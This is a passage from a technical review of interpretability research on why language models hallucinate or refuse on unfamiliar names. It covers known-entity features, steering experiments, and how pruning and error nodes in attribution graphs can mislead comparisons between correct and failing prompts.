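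To get interesting effects, the researchers also had to change the features by amounts that were large compared with their activations on the original prompts. Changes of ordinary size should have been enough if the graph contained the whole mechanism, so the researchers concluded that they had found only part of it.

### The paper that Andrej Karpathy did not write

The mechanism described so far should prevent hallucination, so the researchers next studied a case where the model hallucinated without any intervention. They asked it to name one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not write. This was a reasonable guess once the model had begun to answer, but the researchers still needed to explain why it began to answer.

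For comparison, they made the same request about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and one of the study's authors. The model replied that it could not confidently name a paper of his. The graph resembled the one for Batkin. Chat-format features and two apparent unknown-name features activated the can't-answer features, and none of the known-answer features from the Jordan prompt were active. When the researchers activated those known-answer features, the unknown-name and can't-answer features became weaker and the model made up an answer. The effect grew stronger as they raised the activation.

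On the Karpathy prompt, several known-answer and known-entity features were active without any intervention, though more weakly than on the Jordan prompt. They inhibited both the unknown-name and the can't-answer features. Suppressing them substantially made both groups more active, and eventually the model refused to name a paper.

Weak recognition can be enough to keep the can't-answer feature inactive, because that feature activates only when its total input reaches a threshold. In the invented example, if the inhibition were −1.3, half of what it was for Jordan, and the unknown-name features were inactive, the total input would be 2.0 − 1.3 = 0.7. This is below the threshold of 1.0, so the can't-answer feature would be inactive, as it was for Jordan. Later steps in this path would therefore receive the same input whether recognition was strong or weak.

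On this account, the model hallucinated because it recognised a name and treated that as a sign that it knew the answer. A model can recognise Karpathy because it has learned, for example, that he works on deep learning, without having learned the titles of his papers. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the circuits that determine whether the model treats a question as answerable may be separate from those that retrieve the answer. If so, the model can treat a question as answerable even when it can't retrieve the answer. They leave open whether the known-answer features reflect any deeper knowledge of what the model knows or only a plausible guess based on the names in the question.

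The comparison with Batson can't settle this because it changes the name but not the question. A famous name differs from an obscure one both in how familiar it is and in how many facts the model has learned about the person. A better pair would keep Karpathy's name and change the question, using one question that the model answers correctly and one for which it makes up an answer. If the known-answer features were equally active on both, they would be responding to the name. If they were more active on the question the model gets right, they would also carry some information about the answer.

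### Known and unknown entities in open models

The Haiku study followed earlier work on open models. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for known-entity and unknown-entity features in Gemma 2, a family of small models from Google. They used sparse autoencoders, which resemble transcoders but learn to reconstruct their own input, in this case the residual stream. Sparse autoencoders yield features without a graph of the connections between them, but the researchers could compare thousands of names at once.

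They collected 7,487 basketball players, 10,895 films, 7,904 cities and 8,448 songs from the database Wikidata, and asked the model to complete facts about each one, such as who directed a film. They classed an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong, and discarded those in between. Then they recorded which features were active on the last token of each name. For each feature $j$ they computed

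$$s_j = f_j^{\text{known}} - f_j^{\text{unknown}}$$

where $f_j$ is the share of names in each group on which the feature is active. A score near 1 marks a feature that is active on almost all known names and almost no unknown ones. Swapping the two terms gives the score for unknown-entity features. To find general features, they took each feature's lowest score across the four types of entity and chose the feature for which this was highest.

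The resulting pair of features distinguished known from unknown entities across all four types. The unknown-entity feature was active on invented variants such as the film "20 Angry Men" and the Beatles song "Turquoise Submarine", and the known-entity feature was active on the real titles. The researchers also tested 283 songs released after the models' training cutoff. In the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, the unknown-entity feature was active on 53% of them and the known-entity feature on 6%.

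Token predictability alone does not explain such features. The tokens of a famous name are easier to predict than those of an obscure one, so the features might only have been detecting unusual sequences of letters. Ferrando and colleagues tested this on ordinary web text by comparing each feature's activation with the probability the model had given to the token. Across three models, the correlations were never above 0.07, although the unknown-entity features did tend to be active on somewhat less predictable tokens.

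They asked the chat version of the 2-billion-parameter model 100 questions about unknown entities. Adding the unknown-entity feature's decoder vector to the residual stream made the model refuse almost every time. Adding the known-entity feature's vector reduced refusals slightly, and in one example it made the model invent facts about a non-existent player. In a separate experiment, they altered the model's weights so that no part of it could write in the unknown-entity direction, and refusals fell sharply. The autoencoders had learned their features from the base model, which suggests that fine-tuning for chat connected refusals to a distinction the model already made. This agrees with the Haiku account.

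They also found an effect on attention that an attribution graph could not show, because the graph takes attention patterns as given. Certain attention heads, the units that make up a layer's attention, copy facts from the name to the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. These heads attend more strongly to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the unknown-entity vector to a known name reduced attention to the name. Recognition may therefore affect whether the model retrieves a fact, as well as whether it refuses.

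The effects were less consistent in other models. In the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, they were weaker. The top unknown-entity feature lowered attention significantly more than a random feature in only one of ten comparisons, though the second-ranked feature did so in nine. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, adding the unknown-entity vector increased refusals, but adding the known-entity vector did not reduce them. This missing reduction matters because the account of hallucination depends on recognition suppressing a refusal.

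The same study found evidence that recognising an entity is at least partly separate from being right about it. The researchers searched for features whose activation just before the answer differed between right and wrong answers, using only questions that a chat model had answered. They found one in an earlier 2-billion-parameter Gemma model that is otherwise active on text about undisclosed or undetermined facts, such as a fire whose cause is still under investigation. Given a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, the feature's activation could be used to tell which was wrong about 73% of the time. The model's activations therefore contained some information about whether its answer would be wrong, even when it went on to answer.

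### The same features at ordinary activations

Ferrando and colleagues added vectors about twice as long as the residual stream, which put the model in a state far from anything an ordinary prompt produces. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, replicated the result and then tried activations that occur naturally. On 400 questions about unknown entities, the original intervention raised the share on which the model gave no substantive answer from 33% to 79%.

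They then set the unknown-entity feature to a value near the top of its natural range, only at the last token of the name. Abstentions rose by 1.5 percentage points, which was not distinguishable from zero. At the far higher value that the original intervention reaches, abstentions rose by 12 points.

Their next test is close to a comparison of two graphs. They matched 148 questions about known entities with similar questions about unknown ones. The model abstained 27.7 percentage points more often on the unknown ones. They copied the unknown-entity feature's value from each unknown prompt into its known partner and measured how much of that gap appeared:

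$$\rho = \frac{\text{rise in abstentions after copying the value}}{\text{natural gap in abstentions}}$$

A value of 1 would mean that the feature alone reproduced the whole difference between the prompts. The result was 0.12 (about 3 percentage points) for the unknown-entity feature and 0.05 for the known-entity feature. Copying values in the opposite direction removed 0.07 and 0.20 of the gap, respectively. None of these four effects was distinguishable from zero.

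Che and Li also varied recognition without changing the entity, by asking questions about the same thing under a common name and a rare one, such as the video game Battlefield Play4Free and its abbreviation BFP4F. The common name raised accuracy by 11.2 points and raised the known-entity feature's value. Copying the whole residual stream at the name from the common-name prompt into the rare-name prompt recovered 10.6 points of that gain, but copying only the feature's value recovered none of it.

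So the relevant information was present at the name, but that one feature did not carry it. It could be spread over many features. In Llama 3.1, Che and Li computed the average difference between the residual streams for known and unknown entities and copied each prompt's value along that direction. This reproduced 89% of the gap in abstentions. Removing the same information from the unknown prompts eliminated only 7% of the gap, which suggests that the model has other routes to a refusal. In Gemma, copying reproduced 27% of the gap and removal eliminated 61%.

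The unknown-entity feature separates known from unknown names, and a strong intervention on it causes refusals, but its natural difference between two matched prompts accounts for little of the difference in behavior. A clear difference in a feature between two prompts can therefore establish little about why the model responds to them differently. These results don't refute the Haiku study, which changed groups of features in a much larger model, but that study also relied on strong interventions.

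*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for invented places and facts, such as the capital of "Norlandia". In the chat version of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, a simple classifier on the residual stream separated 50 questions about fake entities from 50 about real ones without error from layer 5 onwards. One sparse autoencoder feature was active on 88% of the fake entities and none of the real ones, but amplifying it by a factor of up to 50 did not change how often the model refused. Adding the direction of the average difference between the two groups made refusals rarer.

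One study compared a direction that detects fake entities with one that produces refusals, both derived from the model's output vocabulary, and found an angle of about 83 degrees between them, close to a right angle. The angle was similar in four models and was present before fine-tuning. Detection was perfect, but that result is less impressive because many of the names look invented. The length of the name's embedding vector, which is fixed before the model does any computation, was enough to classify 83% of cases correctly. However, the model also separated obscure real entities from common ones, which would be difficult to do by detecting odd spelling alone.

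In *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, Vicentino found the same kind of feature in Qwen3.6-27B, a larger and more recent model. The best one ranked a known entity above an unknown one about 81% of the time. According to Che and Li, steering with it did not make the model's refusals match its knowledge any better, and removing several such features at once increased hallucination. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026), which adapted the approach to Polish, had more success with steering, which could suppress abstention as easily as cause it. It also notes that basing refusals on familiarity makes the model abstain more often on little-known people and places, including those it could have answered questions about.

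The Haiku account requires both that models distinguish familiar from unfamiliar names and that this distinction controls refusals. Together, the replications support the first claim more strongly than the second.

### Refusing by default or answering by default

The Haiku study describes a model that refuses by default, unless recognizing the entity prevents it. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) describes nearly the opposite in Qwen3-1.7B. That model appears to try to answer by default. It makes up an answer when it finds no fact, and needs something extra to refuse.

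Kazei asked the model 784 questions. It answered 235 correctly and 402 wrongly, and refused the other 147. It refused only questions about events after its training data ended, and nearly all such questions name a year. It never refused a question about an obscure earlier fact, although it got about two thirds of these wrong. For instance, when asked who won the Academy Award for Best Actor at the 1968 ceremony, it confidently named the wrong actor. The model seems to have refused more because of the date than because of any sign that it lacked the fact.

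Kazei found directions in the residual stream that turn most made-up answers into the openings of refusals. Pushing the other way turned most refusals into made-up answers but left correct answers intact, so these directions seem to affect whether the model starts to refuse rather than what it knows. A search for a feature specific to made-up answers found none.

That last result also fits the Haiku account, in which a made-up answer likewise comes from missing can't-answer activity rather than from a hallucination feature. If either account is right, a researcher who looks only for features that appear in the failing graph will find nothing that explains the failure. The accounts disagree about what the model does before it recognises anything. The obscure questions don't settle this, even though a model that refused by default should have refused at least some of them. The Academy Awards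 are a familiar subject even if the 1968 winner is not, so Qwen may have treated the question as answerable because it recognised the subject, just as Haiku recognised Karpathy. The two models may also differ because their developers trained them to refuse in different ways.

Kazei's experiments also bear on which token to trace a graph from. Lindsey and colleagues traced the Batkin refusal from its first token, on the assumption that this token reveals the decision to refuse. In Qwen, a push on the residual stream could produce a refusal's opening word every time, but the model went on to refuse in only about a third of these cases and answered the question in the rest. Writing the opening for the model, without changing its internal state, led to the same proportion of refusals. A graph traced from the first token explains how the refusal began, but for some models it may explain little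 about whether the refusal continues.

Whether a model makes up an answer may depend on the type of question as well as the entity. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) tested several models with invented subjects and 15 relations, where a relation is the link between a subject and its answer. For some relations, a single linear map approximately converts the model's representation of the subject into its representation of the answer. The closer the approximation, the more often models made up an answer for an invented subject. One possible reason is that a linear map gives an output for any input, including a name the model has never seen. The study offers no direct evidence for a causal mechanism.

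The Karpathy and Jordan prompts differ in the relation as well as the name, since one is about writing a paper and the other about playing a sport. The known-answer features could therefore have been weaker for Karpathy because of the question, the name or both. The Batson prompt is a better control for the question than the Jordan prompt because it is also about writing a paper. Comparing Batkin with Jordan can't show an effect of the question, because both prompts are about playing a sport.

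### Questions about pictures

Models that take images as well as text can fail in more ways, because they must identify a person or building in a photograph before they can recall facts about them. *Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (2026) trained classifiers on the internal states of four models to distinguish entities unknown to the model from known entities that it failed to identify in the picture. For entities that the model did recognise, classifiers were trained to distinguish facts it never learned from facts it failed to retrieve.

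These distinctions would help in choosing contrast pairs. If a model names the wrong architect for a building in a photograph, a researcher can ask the same question with the building's name in place of the photograph. A correct answer would suggest that the model had failed to recognize the building, and the two graphs could then show whether features for the building were missing when the prompt used the photograph. If the model is wrong both times, comparing the graphs would help little, because neither contains a successful retrieval.

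*Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applied transcoder graphs to hallucinations about images, but compared groups of graphs instead of matched pairs. It used 150 answers from Gemma 3-4B-IT, a small open model. GPT-5 had labelled 50 of them correct and 100 hallucinated. For each graph, the researchers measured properties such as the average number of nodes along a path, how many layers a path crosses, how far information travels between tokens and how evenly activation is spread over the features. Since the two groups contain different questions and pictures, an average difference could reflect harder questions as easily as a mechanism of hallucination. These properties all describe active features and the paths between them, so if these hallucinations arise as the Karpathy one did, from can't-answer features that never became active, the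 measurements would reflect the cause only indirectly.

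## How pruning creates and hides differences

A full attribution graph is too large to read, so researchers prune it to the nodes and edges that matter most to the output. Ameisen and colleagues found that pruning typically leaves about 10% of the nodes and 0.2% of the edges. A pruned graph can still have hundreds of nodes, partly because similar features recur in many layers, as Draye and colleagues note.

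Pruning is riskier for comparing two graphs than for reading one. The algorithm prunes each graph separately, and whether it keeps a node depends partly on the other nodes in that graph. A node can therefore be missing from the failing prompt's graph even though its own role has hardly changed.

### Ranking nodes by influence

The algorithm ranks nodes by their influence on the output along all paths, including those that pass through other features. It first replaces every edge weight with its absolute value and divides by the total arriving at the receiving node, so that each node's inputs sum to 1:

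$$\bar{A}_{ts} = \frac{|A_{s\to t}|}{\sum_r |A_{r\to t}|}$$

Here $s$ is the source, $t$ is the receiving node, and $r$ runs over everything that feeds $t$. The strength of a path is the product of these normalised weights along it. Multiplying the matrix $\bar{A}$ by itself gives the total strength of all two-step paths between each pair of nodes, the third power gives the three-step paths, and so on. Adding them all up gives the influence matrix:

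$$B = \bar{A} + \bar{A}^2 + \bar{A}^3 + \cdots = (I-\bar{A})^{-1} - I$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The sum is finite because edges only run forwards through the model. A graph usually has several output tokens, so the algorithm weights each one by its probability $p_k$ to get a single score for each node:

$$q_s = \sum_k p_k B_{ks}$$

Suppose a graph has one output, which receives 2.0 from a feature T, 1.0 from a token Q and −1.0 from an error node. T receives 3.0 from a token P and 1.0 from Q. Normalised by absolute value, the output's inputs are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and T's are 0.75 and 0.25. T and the error node act only directly on the output, so their influences are 0.5 and 0.25. P acts only through T, so its influence is 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375. Q acts both directly and through T, so its influence is 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.375. The total is 1.5, of which T has a third, P and Q a quarter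 each, and the error node a sixth.

The algorithm sorts the nodes by influence and keeps them, starting from the top, for as long as their cumulative share stays within the pruning threshold. It then normalises the inputs of the remaining nodes again, recalculates their influence and scores each edge:

$$\text{score}_{s\to t} = \bar{A}_{ts}\,q_t$$

For an output token, $q_t$ is its probability. The algorithm keeps the highest-scoring edges until they reach a second threshold.

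Ameisen and colleagues also tested whether influence predicts what happens when a feature is switched off. On 20 prompts, it predicted the effect on the output better than either the direct edge to the output or the feature's activation did. For pairs of features, the rank correlation between one feature's influence on the other and the measured effect was 0.72. Influence is therefore a reasonable guide to which nodes matter, but it is too imprecise for small differences in rank to mean much.

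### Where to cut

The usual thresholds are 80% of the influence for nodes and 98% of what remains for edges. Ameisen and colleagues call this choice arbitrary. They set the values by hand, trying to preserve the important paths while making the graph small enough to read. They also pruned the graph of one acronym prompt at four thresholds:

| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
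| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

Completeness is roughly the share of the nodes' inputs that the graph explains, and here the pruned nodes count as unexplained.

The table also shows roughly how many nodes lie near the cut-off. The first 27 nodes hold about 70% of the influence, an average of 2.6 percentage points each. The next 28 share 10 points, or about 0.36 each, and the 82 after that share another 10, or about 0.12 each. A shift of one percentage point in the cumulative share near the default threshold could therefore add or remove several nodes.

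Two published graphs may have different thresholds. The PyPI page for the circuit-tracer software, *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability*, lists 0.8 and 0.98 as defaults. But the example code from Hanna and colleagues sets the edge threshold to 0.95, and the links to their two case studies open the graphs at node thresholds of 0.6 and 0.7.

Yang and colleagues instead remove every edge whose absolute weight falls below a fixed threshold. Whether an edge survives then depends only on its own weight. This suits comparisons better, though a tiny change in weight can still remove an edge close to the threshold. *DifFRACT* (2026), which traces circuits in image-generating models, keeps the smallest set of nodes that reaches 80% of the influence and never prunes error nodes.

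### A false difference

Suppose that two graphs contain the same five nodes, with these invented shares of the total influence:

| Node | Share, correct prompt | Cumulative | Share, failing prompt | Cumulative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| W | 0.22 | 0.62 | 0.22 | 0.67 |
| X | 0.16 | 0.78 | 0.15 | 0.82 |
| Y | 0.12 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.92 |
| Z | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 1.00 |

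With a threshold of 0.8, the published rule keeps V, W and X on the correct prompt but only V and W on the failing one. X's share fell only from 0.16 to 0.15. The rule dropped X because V's share rose by 0.05, which pushed the cumulative total past 0.8 one node earlier. Someone comparing the pruned graphs would wrongly conclude that the model lost X when it failed. V changed the most, but a list of missing nodes would not include it because it appears in both graphs.

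A slightly different rule moves the problem to a different node. The pseudocode from Ameisen and colleagues leaves out the node that would take the total past the threshold. *DifFRACT* includes it, and the wording on the circuit-tracer package page suggests that the software does too. Under that rule, the correct graph keeps V, W, X and Y, while the failing graph keeps only V, W and X. Y seems to have disappeared, although its share fell only from 0.12 to 0.10.

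Removing a node also changes the apparent strength of the edges that remain. If a feature receives 2.0 from V, 1.0 from W and 1.0 from X, the normalised weights are 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25. If pruning removes X only from the failing prompt's graph, the algorithm rescales the other two weights to 0.67 and 0.33. The edges from V and W then look stronger on the failing prompt even if their original weights are the same on both prompts.

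An edge can vanish for a similar reason, because its score depends on the influence of the node that receives it. If an edge supplies 30% of a feature's input and the feature's influence falls from 0.20 to 0.05, the edge's score falls from 0.06 to 0.015. The edge may then drop below the cut-off even though its weight is unchanged.

These artefacts follow from the algorithm, but that doesn't show how often they occur in real contrast pairs. *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (2026) gives some reason to expect them when a model fails. It compared 500 correct and 500 incorrect answers per dataset from models that answer questions using retrieved documents, and found that influence was more concentrated in a few dominant nodes when the answer was wrong. A concentrated graph reaches the 80% threshold with fewer nodes, so its pruned version will be smaller even if all the same features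 are active. This can also affect the pruned-graph node counts that *CodeCircuit* (2026) and *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) use to help predict errors.

Pruning can also hide the features that decide the answer. In Hanna and Ameisen's graphs, the noun features that help Qwen-3 models choose "an" over "a" carried only a small proportion of the influence. Most of the influence probably passed through features that promote both articles. A strict threshold is more likely to keep these general features, which are likely to appear in both graphs of a contrast pair, than the weaker features that separate success from failure.

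### Signs, uncertain answers and long prompts

Influence is calculated from the absolute values of edge weights, so it doesn't distinguish activation from inhibition. Suppose a feature receives 3.0 from various sources and −1.0 from node P on the correct prompt, but 3.0 and +1.0 on the failing one. P has switched from inhibiting the feature to activating it, and the feature's total input has doubled from 2.0 to 4.0. But P supplies a quarter of the absolute input both times, so its influence through this feature would be the same if nothing further along the path changed. The original edge weights do show the reversal. Ameisen and colleagues mention setting negative edges to zero instead of taking absolute values, but then a purely inhibitory path would have no influence, and pruning would remove it.

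Weighting by output probability also affects the comparison when the model is less confident on one of the prompts. Suppose a feature supplies a fifth of the input to the right token and nothing to any other. If the token has a probability of 0.90, the feature's influence is 0.18. If the probability is 0.40, the influence is 0.08, although the feature still supplies a fifth of the token's input. The rest of the weight goes to nodes that support competing tokens. This can happen even on prompts the model gets right, such as the Dallas one, where the four tokens ranked below "Austin" shared 21% of the probability. Tracing both graphs from one fixed target avoids this effect.

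A node's share also depends on the length of the paths in its graph. The total influence of all nodes equals the average number of steps from a starting node to the output, because a path of three steps contributes to the influence of three nodes. In the example with P, Q and T, half the influence travels one step and half travels two, so the total is 1.5. A node with an influence of 0.30 therefore has a 12% share when the average path has 2.5 steps and a 10% share when it has 3. *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* found deeper graphs for correct answers, so the same influence could be a smaller share on the correct prompt than on the failing one.

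According to Hanna and colleagues, the number of active features grows in proportion to prompt length. A longer prompt thus spreads influence over more nodes. A feature active at three positions counts as three nodes, and each may fall below the cut-off even if their combined influence would have exceeded it. *DifFRACT* merges these nodes before pruning, which reduced its graphs from a median of about 10,000 nodes to between 900 and 1,000. The merged node records the feature's activation at each position, but the graph no longer has separate edges for each position, which a researcher may need to identify which word caused the difference.

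Software limits can affect one prompt of a pair and not the other. For example, circuit-tracer has a default limit of 7,500 features. At a hundred active features per token, a prompt reaches this limit at 75 tokens, so a 60-token prompt would have a complete graph and a 90-token prompt would not. Raising the limit takes more memory and time. In *The Residual Stream*, Neuronpedia, a website where people can make graphs without writing code, announced graphs for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen-3. It limited prompts to 64 tokens and planned to raise that limit. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes build a graph outwards from the output, tracing only the most influential nodes found so far. They treat untraced nodes as error nodes, so the nodes that feed them get no credit for their influence along that path. Stopping at different points on the two prompts can therefore create a difference in the earlier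 layers.

### Going back to the full graphs

The simplest safeguard is to use the pruned graphs only to choose which nodes to examine. A researcher takes every node that appears in either pruned graph and looks up its activation, influence and signed edges in both full graphs. In the invented example, these nodes are V, W and X, which change by +0.05, 0 and −0.01. X no longer looks important, and V becomes the node to investigate because it changes the most.

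This requires saving the full graphs, which can be large, but the model has to run again only if a node is inactive on one prompt and the researcher wants to know what kept it inactive. Nodes that pruning removed from both graphs remain hidden. The method is an inference from how the algorithm works, but it extends the Jordan and Batkin study's practice of keeping every feature that is active on at least one prompt.

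Hanna and Ameisen measured how much influence passes through a chosen set of features instead of checking whether each one survived pruning. In each graph, they counted a feature as a noun feature if it was active at the last word of the prompt and either promoted the upcoming noun or had that noun in at least five of its ten most activating texts. They compared the share of influence passing through these features when the model was right and when it was wrong. On prompts that called for "an", the share tended to be higher when the model was right, but on prompts that called for "a", the difference was smaller and in the opposite direction. This method avoids the pruning cut-off, but it only works when the researcher already knows what kind of feature to look for.

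Varying the threshold shows whether a difference depends on where the cut-off falls. In the example, X enters the correct graph at a threshold of 0.78 and the failing graph at 0.82, so the graphs disagree about X only between those values. A feature that is inactive on the failing prompt would be missing from that prompt's graph at every threshold. The check needs no new tracing, since the ranking stays the same, but a higher threshold gives the researcher more to read. On the acronym prompt, raising it from 0.8 to 0.95 increases the graph from 55 nodes to 236. Ameisen and colleagues varied the threshold to see how much of a single graph they could remove, and it is an inference that the same procedure can test a difference between two graphs. Varying the threshold can't correct for ignored signs or for features that a software limit left out.

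### How much do paraphrases differ?

Even a difference in the full graphs may be unrelated to the failure, because any change of wording alters some features. A researcher can estimate the size of such changes by comparing graphs for several paraphrases that the model answers correctly.

*Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) made a similar comparison with a different tracing method, for models that grade text. It measured overlap as the number of edges that two circuits share divided by the number found in either. For one task in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, circuits overlapped by about 75% when the instruction was reworded. Circuits from two halves of the same data overlapped by 65–70%, and random sets of edges by less than 5%, so rewording made no more difference than a new sample of data. Renaming the labels in the prompt reduced the overlap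 by a further 10 to 25 points. In the worst case, with only the top 50 edges kept, the overlap was about as low as between different tasks. Since the result can depend on how many edges are kept, the paraphrases need to be pruned at the same threshold as the contrast pair.

Graphs can overlap imperfectly even when the prompt stays the same. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* traced graphs from a concept's score at successive layers. Graphs from neighbouring layers overlapped by about 0.9 from the early middle layers onwards, and by much less in the earliest layers.

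In *Prompt PerturbAItions*, Shimgekar, Goyal and colleagues (2026) measured how transcoder graphs from three small open models change when a single word, such as "please", "banana" or an insult, follows a question. The influence of randomly chosen nodes changed by an average of 45%, up or down, and their activation by 122%. Even the quarter of nodes with the steadiest activations changed in influence by 40%. These are percentage changes, so small starting values can inflate them. On the questions whose features the researchers listed, the most active feature on an altered prompt typically represented the added word.

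These figures are only a rough guide to harmless variation, because the added words also made the models less accurate. Gemma-2 2B answered 24% of the questions correctly without an added word and 20% with a polite word added. Some of the changes in the graphs may therefore have contributed to new mistakes. A cleaner baseline would include only wordings that the model answers correctly.

Such a baseline also needs many paraphrases. Suppose a researcher has five correct paraphrases and flags any node whose influence on the failing prompt lies outside their range. If the failing prompt were just another paraphrase, each node would have a one-in-three chance of being flagged, because the sixth value is as likely as any other to be the highest or the lowest. In a graph of 55 nodes, that would mean about 18 false alarms. With 20 paraphrases, there would be about five false alarms, but the researcher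 would have to build 20 graphs and match the positions in all of them. Choosing a few nodes to test in advance, or repeating the comparison on new contrast pairs, would further reduce the number of false alarms.

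## Error nodes and fixed attention patterns

Comparing full graphs avoids the artefacts of pruning, but even a full graph doesn't explain what the error nodes contain or why the model attends to particular positions. If a failure begins in either of these parts of the computation, the graphs of the correct and failing prompts may differ for no visible reason, or they may look alike even though the model's answers differ.

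### How much of a graph is error

Each error node represents the error vector $e = y - \hat{y}$ for one layer and token position, where $y$ is the true MLP output and $\hat{y}$ is the transcoder's reconstruction. The vector depends on earlier layers, because the MLP layer and the transcoder both take the residual stream as input. But the part the transcoder misses comes from the MLP layer's own neurons, which respond nonlinearly, so no exact linear edges lead into the error node. A researcher who traces a difference back to an error node learns its layer, its position and how strongly it affected later nodes, but can't trace the difference any further back.

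Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much of a graph depends on error nodes. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, give the exact formulas. Both scores use influence, the normalised strength of all paths from one node to another. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that starts from the tokens of the prompt:

$$R = \sum_{s \in \text{embeddings}} B_{os}$$

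Here $o$ is the output and $B$ is the influence matrix. Every path, followed back far enough, starts at either an embedding node or an error node, so the error nodes account for the remaining $1-R$, the error share. The completeness score concerns only the immediate inputs of each node:

$$f_t = \sum_{s \notin \text{errors}} \bar{A}_{ts}, \qquad C = \frac{\sum_t B_{ot}\,f_t}{\sum_t B_{ot}}$$

The quantity $f_t$ is the fraction of node $t$'s input that comes from tokens and features. The score averages $f_t$ over all features and the output, weighting each feature by its influence and the output by 1.

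The two scores differ in the earlier example with tokens P and Q and feature T. The output takes half of its input from T, a quarter from Q and a quarter from an error node, while T takes all of its input from P and Q. The two tokens each have an influence of 0.375, so the replacement score is 0.75. The output has an influence of 1 and a fraction $f$ of 0.75, while T has an influence of 0.5 and an $f$ of 1, so the completeness score is (0.75 + 0.5) / 1.5 = 0.83.

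The replacement score counts only paths that start at a prompt token rather than an error node, so long paths lower it more than they lower completeness. If every node took 80% of its input from tokens and features, a one-step path would keep 0.8 of its strength and a three-step path only 0.51. On the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via" (completed by "telephone"), Ameisen and colleagues report a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61 with a cross-layer transcoder, and 0.78 and 0.37 with per-layer transcoders. Completeness is almost the same, so the large gap in replacement probably comes from the longer paths with per-layer transcoders. As a rough check, raising each completeness score to the power of the average path length on their Copenhagen prompt (2.3 steps for cross-layer, 3.7 for per-layer) gives 0.60 and 0.40.

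The same effect can mislead a comparison of a correct and a failing prompt. A deeper graph will have a lower replacement score even when each step is equally well explained, so it is safer to compare both the replacement and completeness scores. A drop in the replacement score alone suggests a change in depth. A drop in the completeness score means that error nodes supply more of the input to the nodes that most influence the output.

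The size of the errors depends on the model and the transcoder. In their largest training runs, Ameisen and colleagues had a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5% for the 18-layer research model, with 10 million features, and 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, with 30 million. Draye and colleagues report replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness of about 0.95 for two small models, GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. For the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model, Zhuo and colleagues reached a replacement score of 0.62 and completeness of 0.90 with a transcoder that left 27% of the variance in MLP outputs unexplained. These studies used different prompts, so their scores can't be used to rank the transcoders.

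The average also hides large differences between layers. When Zhuo and colleagues allowed the same number of active features in each of Qwen's 36 layers, the unexplained share was 5–12% in the first few layers, over 40% in layers 15 to 19 and under 4% in the last. Letting the transcoder use more of its features in the difficult layers lowered the error there by only 1.3 to 1.6 percentage points. A failure that begins in the middle layers is therefore more likely to end up in error nodes than one that begins near the input or output.

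Ameisen and colleagues and Zhuo and colleagues computed their graph scores only on prompts where the model predicts the correct next token. This is the main weakness of these figures for a study of failures, because the failing prompt in a contrast pair may not be covered as well as the correct one.

A smaller error doesn't always mean a better explanation of the answer. In the comparison by Zhuo and colleagues, the transcoder with the worst reconstruction had the second-best replacement score. They attribute this to its having more active features for influence to pass through. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons of each MLP layer and trained a linear correction on top. This model matched the original's predictions better than one with transcoders, although it reconstructed the MLP outputs much less accurately. Some of what a transcoder gets right or wrong therefore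 has little effect on what the model writes. Shabalin and Piotrowski point out that using every neuron as a node gives a perfect replacement score of 1.0, because it leaves no error, but no one could read such a graph.

### Rare names and unusual text

A transcoder learns a limited number of features from its training text. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) cites earlier work on chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, which found that a concept's frequency predicts whether an autoencoder learns a feature for it. A transcoder is likely to have a feature for a famous athlete but not for an obscure one. When the model processes the obscure athlete's name, whatever its MLP layers compute about that person has to be captured by generic features or left in the error.

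Models also tend to fail on rare names and unusual text. If one prompt in a contrast pair uses a famous name and the other an obscure one, the transcoder may therefore cover the two prompts unequally even before the model makes a mistake. Ameisen and colleagues describe an extreme case, an obfuscated request that Haiku refused. Nearly all the nodes on the obfuscated words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace the features behind the refusal back to the prompt. They note that the text was very unlike the transcoder's typical inputs. The model handled the text well enough to refuse, so a graph full of error nodes does not prove that the model was confused.

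### What a larger error share could mean

If the failing prompt's graph has a larger error share than the correct one's, the model's MLP layers may have produced something they don't produce on inputs the model handles well, which led to the mistake. Or they may have done something ordinary for which the transcoder has no feature. Both would raise the error share by the same amount, since $e$ depends on both the model and the transcoder. Even if a high error share helps to predict mistakes across many graphs, it doesn't show which explanation is right for any one of them.

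The most direct control is a set of correct prompts of equal rarity. Suppose the error share is 0.30 for a famous name that the model gets right and 0.47 for an obscure name that it gets wrong. If obscure names that the model gets right have an average share of 0.45, rarity accounts for 0.15 of the 0.17 difference, leaving 0.02 for the failure to explain. The reverse control is a mistake on a familiar subject in ordinary words, such as Qwen3-1.7B's wrong answer for the winner of the 1968 Best Actor award. A large error share on such prompts would be harder to blame on the transcoder.

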